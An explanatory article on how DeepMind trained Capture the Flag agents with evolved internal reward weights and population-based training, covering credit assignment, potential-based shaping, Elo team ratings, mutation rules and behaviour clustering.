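# Learned Internal Rewards and Population-Based Training in DeepMind's Capture the Flag and Soccer Agents

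## Why was winning too rare a signal to learn from?

A learned internal reward is one that is adjusted separately for each agent during training, rather than fixed in advance by a programmer. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used such rewards to train teams of agents, first in the video game mode Capture the Flag and later in simulated soccer. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 Capture the Flag agents in parallel by having them play with and against one another. In a tournament with 40 human participants, the agents won more often than strong human players did.

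Training combined a fast process and a slower one. In the fast process, each agent learned by trial and error to collect its own internal reward, which it earned for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. In the slower process, DeepMind's system compared the agents by their chances of winning and replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, which changed how much each event was worth. Match results therefore decided which agents survived, but winning was not part of the reward that each agent learned to maximize. DeepMind's public account, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), describes agents that learn from a single signal per match, whether their team won, but this is accurate only for the slower process.

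The researchers also trained an agent that was rewarded only for winning, and it learned nothing.

### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by taking actions in an environment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard vocabulary. Before each action the agent may observe part of the environment, and after each action it may receive a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In DeepMind's agents, the policy was a neural network that took in what the agent had observed so far and output a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more probable.

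"More reward" here means more over time. The quantity an agent maximizes is its expected return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. A low discount factor makes for a short-sighted agent. A high one brings distant rewards into view, along with all the chance events that lie between the action and the reward.

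### The game

Capture the Flag is a mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. DeepMind used a modified version with less violent imagery and the same mechanics. Each team has a base and a flag. To score a capture, a player touches the flag at the opposing base to pick it up, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be at its base at that moment. Players can tag opponents from a distance with a disc gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they were carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up and can try to finish the run. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

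The agents trained in two-against-two matches. Each agent saw only its own first-person view, a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, 15 times a second. For each image, it chose one of 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, moving, jumping and tagging, which comes to 4,500 actions per player in five minutes. The agents had no map and could not communicate with team-mates outside the game. Memorizing a level would not have helped much, because the layout changed from match to match. Indoor games took place in newly generated mazes, and outdoor games took place on one of 1,000 landscapes.

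### One result for 4,500 actions

The agent gets one result after all those actions and has to work out which of them deserve the credit. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues quote his formulation: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They give the example of picking up a key, which matters only if the agent later opens the door, so the value of an early action depends on what follows it. Similarly, picking up a flag doesn't count toward winning until somebody carries it home.

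Discounting makes matters worse. Jaderberg and colleagues set γ to 0.99, and at 15 steps a second this is how much of a reward's value survives a given delay:

| Delay | Steps | Value now of a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 0.86 |
| 10 seconds | 150 | 0.22 |
| 30 seconds | 450 | 0.011 |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.00012 |
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At the start of a match, a win at the end is discounted to 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰ of its value, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. An error of one part in a billion in the agent's estimate of its return would be some forty billion times larger than that. The result noticeably affects the return only in the last half-minute or so, and by then most matches are presumably decided.

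A higher discount factor would solve the discounting problem, since at γ = 0.9999 a win is worth 0.64 at the first step. But the agent would still have only one number to judge 4,500 of its own actions, and the result also depended on 13,500 actions by its team-mate and two opponents. Good defending in the second minute of a lost match would be penalised along with everything else the agent did. Such errors average out over enough matches, but the number needed is very large. Learning would be especially hard at the start, because agents that move at random seldom carry a flag home, so many of their matches should end in goalless draws that offer nothing to learn from.

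Wins were too rare for DeepMind's method to learn from. Jaderberg and colleagues gave an agent +1 at the end of a match for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and had four copies of it play each other. They reported "no learning", and the agent's skill stayed close to that of a player acting at random. A second agent with the same network and practice partners received Quake's standard points during play, and it improved. Since the two agents differed only in their reward, the reward explains the failure. The experiment tested only one learning method with one discount factor, and another method might be able to learn from wins alone.

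### Shaping rewards and how they go wrong

The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra, more frequent reward for progress towards the real goal. The idea comes from animal training. In the university lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Quake's standard points serve a similar purpose in Capture the Flag.

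The agent may learn to collect the extra reward and neglect the goal. Parr gives the example of a soccer robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for driving towards the destination but did not penalize it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

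*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) models the bicycle's road as a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal at the end gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so a rider who shuttles between two positions gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips are worth more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

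Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to every state of the environment. Then, whenever the agent passes from a state s to a state s′, add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. When the bonuses are discounted by their delay and summed over a match of T steps, the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero once the match is over, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives the intuition that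 no cycle through a sequence of states can yield a net benefit. On Klassen's road, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a bonus of 3 for each step forward and −3 for each step back, so the shuttling rider gains nothing from the bonuses and still incurs the penalty for each move.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or shifting them all equally, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless one knows more about the environment. Such a change may be harmless in a particular game, but no one can guarantee that without knowing something about the game.

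### Why game events carry no guarantee

Rewards for game events usually fall outside the safe form, because events can repeat and no later penalty has to cancel the reward. Quake awards 1 point for picking up a flag, for example, and an agent can pick up the flag, lose it to a tag, wait for the opponents to return it, and pick it up again for another point. A potential-based version could set Φ to 1 while the agent holds the flag and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the agent would then receive 0.99 for picking up the flag, a penalty of 0.01 for every further step it holds the flag, and a penalty of 1 for losing it. The discounted total for the whole episode would be zero.

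An agent can earn more Quake points in a loss than in a win. A player gets 6 points for a capture, 1 for a pick-up and 1 for tagging an opponent who has no flag, and loses none when the opponents score. An agent that picks up the flag, captures it and does nothing else gets 7 points in a 1–0 win, while one that tags ten opponents who have no flag gets 10 in a 0–3 loss.

As Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note, the 1999 guarantee was also limited to a single agent in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment whose rules for how it changes stay fixed. A Capture the Flag agent shares its environment with three other players who are also learning, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

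Designing a good potential is difficult because it is hard to know what to put into it. Wiewiora proved that, for several common learning algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with the potential as its first guess of how good each state is. The ideal guess would be the true value of every state under the best policy, but anyone who had those values would hardly need to train an agent. In easy cases a rough guess is enough. Klassen describes one of the 1999 experiments, in which an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in a fixed order and could not lose them once collected. The potential combined the number of flags already collected with an estimate of the distance left. A comparable potential for Capture the Flag would have to estimate a team's prospects when, for example, both flags are missing and one player is waiting to reappear,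 on a map that nobody has seen before.

Potential-based shaping, the safe form, may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found that it led to only marginally faster learning than ordinary shaping. But it was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards the designer chose. That sensitivity is the problem with a list of event rewards, because someone has to decide how many tags a capture is worth.

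### Letting match results set the weights

DeepMind left that decision to selection. Each agent started with its own reward weights, the numbers that set how much each event adds to or subtracts from its internal reward. Agents whose weights led them to win passed those weights on with small changes. This tested every set of weights against winning, so an agent that had learned to make many tags but lose would be a candidate for replacement. Selection does not, however, restore the kind of guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved.

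Match results are too rare to teach a policy, but they can guide the slower process of population-based training. This process sets only 13 reward weights and a handful of other numbers, and it can evaluate each agent over many matches. The policy, by contrast, must choose among 540 actions 4,500 times a match.

The procedure is called population-based training, or PBT. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it mainly to tune hyperparameters, the settings of a learning process that the learner does not itself learn, such as the size of each adjustment to the network. Many models train at the same time, and the system periodically replaces a weak one with a copy of a stronger one, slightly mutates the copied hyperparameters and resumes training. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues,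 2019) describes the same method of copying and mutation. In Capture the Flag, PBT also mutated the reward weights.

PBT was suitable because it can select models by a different score from the one they train on, although the two should be correlated. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a toy problem. The real score is 1.2 minus the squares of two numbers, both of which start at 0.9, so the best possible score is 1.2. One learner can shrink only the first number, and another only the second. Each improves steadily by its own measure but gets stuck at a real score of about 0.4. If a learner could copy the other's numbers and then train with a different emphasis, it could shrink both.

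DeepMind compared the agents' skill using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, by amounts that depend on the opponent's strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. In the standard formula, players with equal ratings have even chances, a lead of 200 points gives about a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Jaderberg and colleagues adapted the formula to teams. Because only differences between ratings matter, they set the scale by giving one of Quake's scripted computer opponents a rating of 1,000.

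## How did Capture the Flag agents evolve their own rewards?

Each Capture the Flag agent had its own set of 13 reward weights, one for each kind of game event, and received the matching weight as its reward whenever an event occurred. A fast inner loop trained the agent to play better under its current weights, while a slower outer loop changed those weights, at most once per thousand games for any one agent.

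### Two objectives

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the two loops as maximizing two different quantities at the same time. The inner loop maximizes the agent's expected internal return:

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ Σ γᵗ w_p(ρ_p,t) ], with the sum running from t = 0 to T.

The outer loop maximizes the probability of winning:

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | π) = E[ P(agent p's team wins) ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
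|---|---|
| p | The agent's number, from 1 to 30 |
| π_p | Agent p's policy |
| π | The policies of the whole population |
| w_p | Agent p's table of reward weights |
| ρ_p,t | The game's signal to agent p at step t, which identifies any event that has just occurred |
| w_p(ρ_p,t) | Agent p's internal reward at step t, which is zero if nothing has occurred |
| γ | The discount factor, 0.99 for every agent |
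| T | The end of the match, about 4,500 steps after the start |
| φ_p | Agent p's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate |
| E | The average over everything that chance decides: the map, the other three players and the actions that all four players take |

The vertical bar means "given". In J_inner, the agent's learning changes only the policy and keeps the table w_p fixed. In J_outer, the table and the hyperparameters change. A draw counts as a win half the time.

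No reward appears in J_outer. The reward weights affect the chance of winning only through the policy that an agent learns from them, which the researchers express in a third line:

π_p = optimise(J_inner, w_p, φ_p).

Evaluating a table of weights requires training an agent on it and measuring how often the agent's team wins. Population-based training revises the tables while the agents are still learning, so it doesn't need a complete training run for every candidate table.

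The two loops need different objectives because an agent could raise J_inner without playing any better. If the inner loop could change w_p, it could multiply every weight by ten, and the internal return would rise tenfold with no change in play. Internal returns also can't be used to compare agents, because each agent measures its return in its own units, whereas winning means the same thing for all of them.

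In DeepMind's 2019 account, Jaderberg and colleagues write that each agent "learns its own internal reward signal". This is true of an agent over the whole of training, but the neural network that plays the game cannot change its reward table. Only the outer loop can, when it replaces the agent with an altered copy of another. The idea of giving an agent its own internal reward predates this work. The 2018 paper cites, among others, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who published *Where do rewards come from?* in 2009.

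### The 13 events

The table below lists the events in the order in which Jaderberg and colleagues give them, with Quake's standard points in the last column.

| Event | Sign of the starting weight | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I am tagged while carrying the flag | − | 0 |
| I am tagged without the flag | − | 0 |
| I capture the flag | + | 6 |
| I pick up the flag | + | 1 |
| I return the flag | + | 1 |
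| My team-mate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| My team-mate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| My team-mate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| I tag an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| I tag an opponent who has no flag | + | 1 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return the flag | − | 0 |

Quake awards points for six of the 13 game events and penalizes none. The agents evolved reward values for all 13, five of them negative, so an agent could lose reward when its opponents scored.

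At each step, the agent's network received the current image, its previous action and its previous reward. The image could reveal some events, since the screen showed the status of the flags, but the network received the game's event signals only as rewards, after the agent's table had converted them. Two agents with different tables could therefore receive different rewards for the same event.

### Starting weights

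Each weight started as ε times the event's sign, where ε is a random number between 0.1 and 10. The researchers drew ε from a log-uniform distribution, so it was as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10.

Jaderberg and colleagues appear to have drawn one ε for each agent rather than a new one for each event. They write that they sampled the starting table "independently for each agent", and in their formula the weight and the sign have an event number but ε does not. An agent that drew ε = 2 would then start with +2 for a capture, +2 for tagging an opponent, −2 for being tagged, and so on through the list.

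On this reading, all 30 agents started with the same relative weights and differed only in scale. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so the agents all began with the same preferences. The scale could still affect learning, because the training objective also contained terms that do not grow with the reward, such as a bonus for varied actions. Relative to the rewards, that bonus would weigh a hundred times more for an agent with ε = 0.1 than for one with ε = 10.

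The researchers drew ε once per agent, so every later difference in relative weights had to come from mutation during training. If they had drawn ε separately for each event, some agents would have started with a capture worth many times as much as a tag and others with the reverse, and selection could have found a good table among the first 30.

Equal weights poorly reflect what wins at Capture the Flag. As with Quake's points, an agent that tags ten opponents in a 0–3 loss can earn more than one that picks up and captures a single flag in a 1–0 win. With ε = 1, the losing agent gets 10 for its tags and loses 3 for the opponents' captures and at least 3 for their pick-ups, for a total of at most 4, while the winning agent gets 2.

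The penalties help more with another fault of Quake's points, which reward an agent each time it picks up the flag, even if it keeps losing it. At ε = 1, the agent gets 1 for the pick-up, then loses 1 when an opponent tags it and another 1 when the opponents return the flag. The total is −1, but discounting shrinks the penalties because they come later. If the agent holds the flag for more than about five seconds before losing it, a failed run still has a positive value at the moment of the pick-up.

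The ratio between weights can decide what an agent should do. Suppose an agent is carrying the opposing flag and is ten seconds from home. It can run straight back, or it can tag an opponent who has no flag, which takes two seconds, and arrive home after 14 seconds instead of ten. With γ = 0.99 and 15 steps a second, the options have these values:

- Running straight home is worth 0.22 × the capture weight.
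- Making the detour is worth 0.74 × the tag weight + 0.12 × the capture weight.

The detour increases an agent's return unless a capture is worth more than 7.4 tags. An agent that maximizes its return should therefore make the detour at the starting weights, where the ratio is 1, and under Quake's points, where it is 6. The detour may not help the team, however, because it removes an opponent for a while but gives the other side four more seconds to stop the run. Match results, unlike the internal return, can show whether it helps, provided that agents with different ratios play enough matches.

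### The 2017 procedure

The outer loop uses population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper. They also used the method for machine translation. It selected systems by their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, but each system learned from an objective other than BLEU.

Before population-based training, researchers had two main ways of choosing hyperparameters. They could train many models in parallel with different settings and keep the best, which uses as much computing on bad settings as on good ones. Or they could train one model, adjust the settings based on the result and start again, which is slow when a single run takes weeks. Population-based training starts like the parallel search but shifts computing from weak models to strong ones during training, and it takes no longer than a single run.

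Population-based training also produces a schedule, since the settings can keep changing as the model learns. The rewards can suit a beginner that cannot find the flag and later change to suit an expert that needs to defend a lead, whereas a fixed table would have to suit both. The weight on picking up the flag fell as training went on.

The 2017 paper builds the procedure out of five functions, each of which has a counterpart in Capture the Flag:

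| Function | General role | In Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|
| step | Make one learning update | Adjust the policy to collect more internal reward |
| eval | Measure performance on the real goal | Estimate the agent's Elo rating from training matches |
| ready | Check whether the model has trained long enough since its last change | Wait 1,000 games |
| exploit | Decide whether to replace the model with a better one | Compare the agent with another from the population |
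| explore | Alter the copied settings | Mutate the reward weights and hyperparameters |

### What playing together added

In the 2017 experiments, the system could score each model by itself, for example by its average return on a task. A Capture the Flag agent has no such score, because its results depend on who else is playing. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), the paper on DeepMind's first soccer agents, credits the Capture the Flag work with extending population-based training to "co-play", in which members of the population play in the same matches. Each agent treats the other players as part of its environment and learns to do well on average across the team-mates and opponents it meets.

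The 30 agents therefore served both as one another's training partners and as the pool from which the outer loop chose. The usual alternative is self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. Jaderberg and colleagues rejected it because it can be unstable, and they expected a varied population to steady the learning. An agent that trains against only one opponent may learn little beyond how to exploit that opponent's habits.

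Because the agents play together, each agent's fitness also depends on the current population. If all 30 improved by the same amount, the differences between their ratings would stay the same.

### Choosing the players

To set up a match, the system first chose a map and picked one agent at random. It then picked three more from the remaining 29, with a preference for agents of similar skill. The probability of picking a candidate was proportional to

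exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6,

where P is the estimated chance that the first agent would beat the candidate. This is a bell curve centred on an even match:

| Chance that the first agent beats the candidate | Probability of selection, relative to an equal opponent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.84 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.49 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.20 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.06 |

Finally, the system assigned the four agents to the red and blue teams at random. Favoring agents of similar skill kept results uncertain, so they helped show which agents were better. Since the curve never reaches zero, agents also met some much stronger or weaker partners and opponents.

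### Playing and learning

Matches ran in 1,920 parallel processes, which Jaderberg and colleagues call arenas. Each arena had four players, so there were 7,680 places in total, or 256 per agent on average. After each five-minute match, the arena drew a new map and four new players.

Agents learned while matches were still in progress. After every 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play, the arena sent each player's observations, actions and rewards to that agent's learner, a separate program. Once a learner had collected 32 of these segments, it calculated one update to the agent's network. The network also predicted its future return, and an update of this type makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than predicted and less probable if it led to less. Because an arena might be using a slightly outdated copy of the policy, the learner corrected for the difference between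 that copy and the current policy.

A single match gives a player 45 segments, enough for about one and a half policy updates. An agent therefore made about 1,400 policy updates in the 1,000 games before its reward weights could change.

Each agent trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 games, equivalent to more than four years of uninterrupted play. Because each game involved four agents, the population played about 3.4 million games in total.

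### Rating agents that play in teams

The outer loop measured each agent's skill by its Elo rating, which takes the strength of the other players into account. Win rate alone would have been a poor measure because matchmaking gave agents opponents of similar skill, which would push every agent's win rate towards a half.

Elo's original formula covers one player against another. Jaderberg and colleagues extended it by assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If D is the blue team's total minus the red team's total, then

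P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For example, a blue team with ratings of 1,100 and 1,000 totals 2,100, and a red team with 1,050 and 950 totals 2,000. Blue's 100-point lead gives it a 64% chance of winning. The system chose the ratings that made the observed results most probable, counting a draw as half a win. Partners changed from match to match, so an agent that kept winning with different team-mates would get a high rating of its own.

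To compare agent A with agent B, the system estimated how two copies of A would do against two copies of B. Each agent's rating then counts twice, so D is twice the difference between them:

P(A's team wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(A − B)/400)).

Setting this to 0.7 gives 10^(−(A − B)/200) = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The base-10 logarithm of 0.43 is about −0.37, so A − B is about 74 points. A lead of 74 points per player gives a team a 70% chance of winning. In a one-against-one game, the lead would have to be twice as large.

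These were predictions about matches that never took place in training, because the system drew the four players of each match without replacement, so no agent ever had itself as a team-mate. A sum of individual ratings would not reveal whether two copies of an agent would get in each other's way, for instance by both chasing the flag and leaving their base empty.

### The 70% rule

Periodically, the system paired each agent with another chosen at random and estimated each one's chance of winning. If the first agent was weak enough by comparison, it copied the stronger one. The exact threshold is unclear. According to the 2018 preprint, an agent copied the other when its estimated win probability was "less than 70%". The preprint then calls that agent "the losing agent", although an agent with a 60% chance of winning would be the stronger of the two.

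One reading is that an agent copied any stronger agent it was compared with. About half of all comparisons would then lead to copying, because a randomly chosen agent is as likely to be weaker than the other as stronger. But the 70% threshold would have no function under this reading, since the weaker agent's chance of winning is always below 50%.

The 70% could instead refer to the stronger agent's chance of winning. The weaker agent would then copy the stronger one only if its own chance was below 30%, which means a gap of at least 74 points per player. This reading would explain the threshold, since it protects agents from being replaced over small differences that may be due to luck.

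Suppose agent A has a rating of 1,200. If agent B has a rating of 1,110, its team has a 26% chance of beating A's, and B copies A under both readings. If B has a rating of 1,160, its team has a 39% chance, and B copies A only under the first reading.

The later soccer work does not resolve the question. Liu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Capture the Flag, state clearly that an agent became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another fell below 47%. In the Capture the Flag formula, this would be a gap of only about ten points per player. Some of the same researchers therefore accepted a nearly even threshold a year later, which makes the first reading less strange. Still, the 30% reading fits the words "70%" better. If it is correct, the Capture the Flag population changed more slowly, and agents with different reward tables had more time to show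 how well they could play.

### Copying

An agent that copied another replaced its own policy network, table of reward weights and hyperparameters with the other agent's. In the example, B would at first play just as A did.

This differs from biological evolution, in which offspring inherit their parents' genes but have to learn their parents' skills. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues cited earlier "Lamarckian" algorithms that also passed on what a model had learned. These are named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who held that animals pass on traits they acquire during life.

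Inheriting the policy saves a great deal of training, but it means the outer loop tests only whether a new reward table can improve, within a limited number of games, an agent that can already play. Late in the run, population-based training could therefore select a table that works well for an expert even if it would be useless to a beginner.

Copying also spread successful tables through the population. If B's altered copy of A's table turned out to be better, other agents, including A, could copy B. In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues published a "genetic tree" tracing how the 30 agents descended from one another through this copying.

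### Mutation

After copying, the system altered the inherited numbers at random. Each had a 5% chance of changing, and a change was either an increase or a decrease of 20%. With 13 reward weights, this comes to 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 changes per copy on average. The distribution is as follows, if each weight changes independently:

| Reward weights changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| One | 35% |
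| Two or more | 14% |

About half of all copies therefore kept the same rewards as the agent they came from. In the other half, typically one event became slightly more or less important. If B inherited a weight of 1 for tagging a flag carrier and that weight happened to increase, B would use 1.2 for that event and keep A's weights for all the others.

Large changes had to build up over many copies. Doubling a weight takes four increases, which multiply it by 2.07. Decreases are slightly more powerful, so three of them roughly halve a weight, to 0.51 of its original value, and an increase followed by a decrease leaves 0.96. In the earlier example of the flag carrier, the capture weight would need eleven increases, with no change in the tag weight, before running straight home became the better choice.

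Raising or lowering a weight by 20% can never change its sign or bring it to zero. The researchers' choice of which events to reward and which to penalize was therefore permanent, and evolution could adjust only the size of each weight. It could reduce the penalty for being tagged, but it could not turn that penalty into a reward. If rewarding flag pickups had turned out to be a mistake, evolution could only have shrunk the weight, and getting it from 1 to below 0.1 would have taken eleven decreases.

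After a mutation, the agent trained for 1,000 games before the outer loop could alter it again. This gave the policy time to adjust to the new rewards. Without the delay, the system would judge the new rewards by a policy trained on the old ones. In the soccer version, Liu and colleagues also prevented other agents from copying the altered agent during the waiting period. The Capture the Flag paper mentions only the limit on further changes.

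The waiting period also limits how much an agent could evolve. In 450,000 games, the outer loop could alter an agent at most about 450 times, and in practice less often, because an agent changed only when it lost a comparison. Even with 450 alterations, a given weight would change only about 22 times on average, with increases and decreases equally likely. A weight would therefore normally rise or fall steadily only if selection favoured the change, although it could also drift some way by chance, particularly if the agent that had it won for other reasons.

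### What else evolved

The outer loop tuned eight other numbers along with the reward weights. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own random starting values, within these ranges:

| Setting | What it controls | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The size of each update to the network | 0.00001 to 0.005 |
| Entropy cost | How strongly training favours varied actions | 0.0005 to 0.01 |
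| Reward-prediction weight | The importance of a side task: predicting rewards from short sequences of images | 0.1 to 1 |
| Pixel-control weight | The importance of a side task: learning to change what is on the screen | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Slow-network period | The number of steps between updates of the slower part of the memory network | 5 to 20 |
| Agreement weight | How closely the fast part must keep to the slow part's predictions | 0.001 to 1 |
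| Prior weight | How closely the slow part's predictions must keep to a fixed distribution | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Gradient scale | How strongly errors in the fast part affect learning in the slow part | 0.1 to 1 |

The last four settings belong to the FTW agent's two-speed memory network. The side tasks gave the network something to learn from when rewards were rare. Seven of the eight settings mutated the same way as the reward weights. For the eighth, the slow network's period, the system drew a new whole number at random from 5 to 19. The discount factor did not evolve.

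Each copy had 13 reward weights and seven other settings that could each change by 20%, and on average one of these 20 numbers did. The outer loop accepted or rejected all of a copy's changes together. If an agent rose in the ratings after its learning rate and its reward for tagging had both changed, the system could not separate their effects, and the next agent to copy it inherited both.

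## What did the evolved Capture the Flag rewards favour, and how did play change?

As training went on, the evolved rewards put less weight on picking up the opponents' flag and more on tagging opponents and stopping them from scoring. Over the same period, agents began following their team-mates and then mostly stopped, and late in training they spent more time defending their own base. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the late rise in defence as "in line with" the larger penalty for conceding a capture, but none of their experiments changed that penalty alone.

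### The published weights

The 2018 preprint shows how three of the 13 reward weights changed over 450,000 games:

| Event | Change in the evolved weight | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I pick up the flag | Large early in training, smaller later | 1 |
| I tag an opponent | Reward roughly doubled | 1, or 2 if the opponent has the flag |
| Opponents capture the flag | Penalty roughly doubled | 0 |

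The researchers do not say whether they plotted the weight for tagging a flag carrier or the weight for tagging any other opponent. The difference matters because a higher reward for tagging carriers encourages agents to protect their flag, while a higher reward for tagging other opponents could draw them into fights that have little to do with the flag.

The preprint has no curves for the other ten events, and Jaderberg and colleagues likewise describe the graph in DeepMind's 2019 account as showing "some of the internal rewards". The missing curves include the agent's own captures and all three events in which a team-mate handles the flag, so it is unclear whether evolution made the agents more team-spirited. In Quake's scoring, a team-mate's capture is worth almost as much as the player's own, while the evolved weights for these two events probably started out equal. If the reward for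 an agent's own captures had grown much larger than the reward for a team-mate's, agents would have had a reason to compete with their team-mates for the flag. If the two rewards had stayed equal, an agent would have received the same reward whether it or a team-mate scored.

The researchers plotted each weight's "relative magnitude", a term they do not define. It presumably means the weight's size compared with the other weights, in which case a curve can rise even though the weight itself stays the same. Suppose all 13 weights have size 1, so each makes up 1/13 of the total, or 7.7%. If one weight doubles, its share rises to 2/14, or 14.3%. If it stays at 1 and the other twelve halve, its share rises to 1/7, which is also 14.3%. The best policy is the same in both cases, because the two sets of weights differ only by a factor of two.

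The large early weight on picking up the flag is a little puzzling. If all of an agent's weights started at the same size, as the formula in the preprint suggests, the pick-up weight must have risen above the others before it fell. But an agent's pick-up weight would mutate at most about once in 20,000 games. A large weight very early in training would be easier to explain if the researchers had drawn a separate random starting size for each event.

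A doubling is not a big change for this process either. If selection had no effect on a weight, the weight would still at least double about 5% of the time after 100 alterations, and about 12% of the time after 450, which is about the maximum for an agent's line of descent. Agreement between the 30 agents would not rule out chance, because they copied their tables from one another and may all have inherited a high penalty from the same ancestor. A second population that evolved the same way from a fresh start would be better evidence that selection favoured the change.

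### What Quake's points leave out

Under Quake's scoring system, an agent loses no points when the opponents score. It still has some reason to defend, because it earns points for tagging a flag carrier and for returning the flag, and because its team cannot score while its own flag is missing. But the points for tagging and returning can also make it worthwhile to let an opponent take the flag.

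Suppose an opponent is about to reach the agent's flag. The agent can tag the opponent immediately for 1 point. Or it can wait until the opponent has picked up the flag, tag the carrier for 2 points and return the flag for 1 more. If the agent catches the carrier with probability p, waiting is worth 3p on average, so it pays whenever p is above one third. Now add a penalty of c for an opposing capture, and suppose that any carrier who gets away goes on to score. Waiting is then worth 3p − c(1 − p), and it beats an immediate tag only if

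p > (1 + c) / (3 + c).

| Penalty for an opposing capture | Waiting pays if the chance of catching the carrier is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (Quake) | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 6 | 78% |

This example leaves out discounting and uses Quake's points for everything else, so its numbers do not apply to the evolved agents. But it shows how a larger penalty can make an agent guard its flag more carefully.

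The researchers fixed the penalty for conceding as negative in advance, so only its size evolved. The large early reward for picking up the flag, which Quake's fixed points cannot provide, makes sense because an agent that has never found the flag cannot learn to carry it home.

### Sorting play into 32 behaviours

To find out how play changed, Jaderberg and colleagues used an algorithm to sort short clips of play into groups, without specifying the tactics in advance. They took the idea from models of mouse behaviour.

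The researchers recorded 1,000 matches for each agent they analysed, with two copies of the agent playing against a pair of Quake's scripted opponents at level 3 of 5. They cut the play into two-second clips of 30 steps. They described each step by the answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as whether the agent was in its home base, whether it could see its team-mate, whether an opponent had just dropped a flag and who was holding each flag. Each clip therefore consisted of 30 × 56 = 1,680 answers.

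A variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks trained together, compressed each clip. The encoder turns a clip into a code of 128 numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the clip from a slightly randomized version of that code. The code can't hold every detail, so the encoder has to keep the information that best distinguishes one clip from another. As a result, similar clips tend to get similar codes.

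The researchers then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the codes of 400,000 clips. The model represents the codes as overlapping clouds, each densest at its centre, with the positions and widths that best fit the data. The researchers used 32 clouds and treated each as a type of behaviour. They counted how often each type occurred to get a profile of an agent's play, which they could compare with the profiles of other agents, the same agent at other stages of training, and human players.

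The researchers named the behaviours by interpreting the groups as, for example, "home base defence" or "teammate following". The 56 questions concern positions and events, so "defence" means that an agent was in the kind of situation a defender would be in. The label does not indicate which reward, if any, led the agent there.

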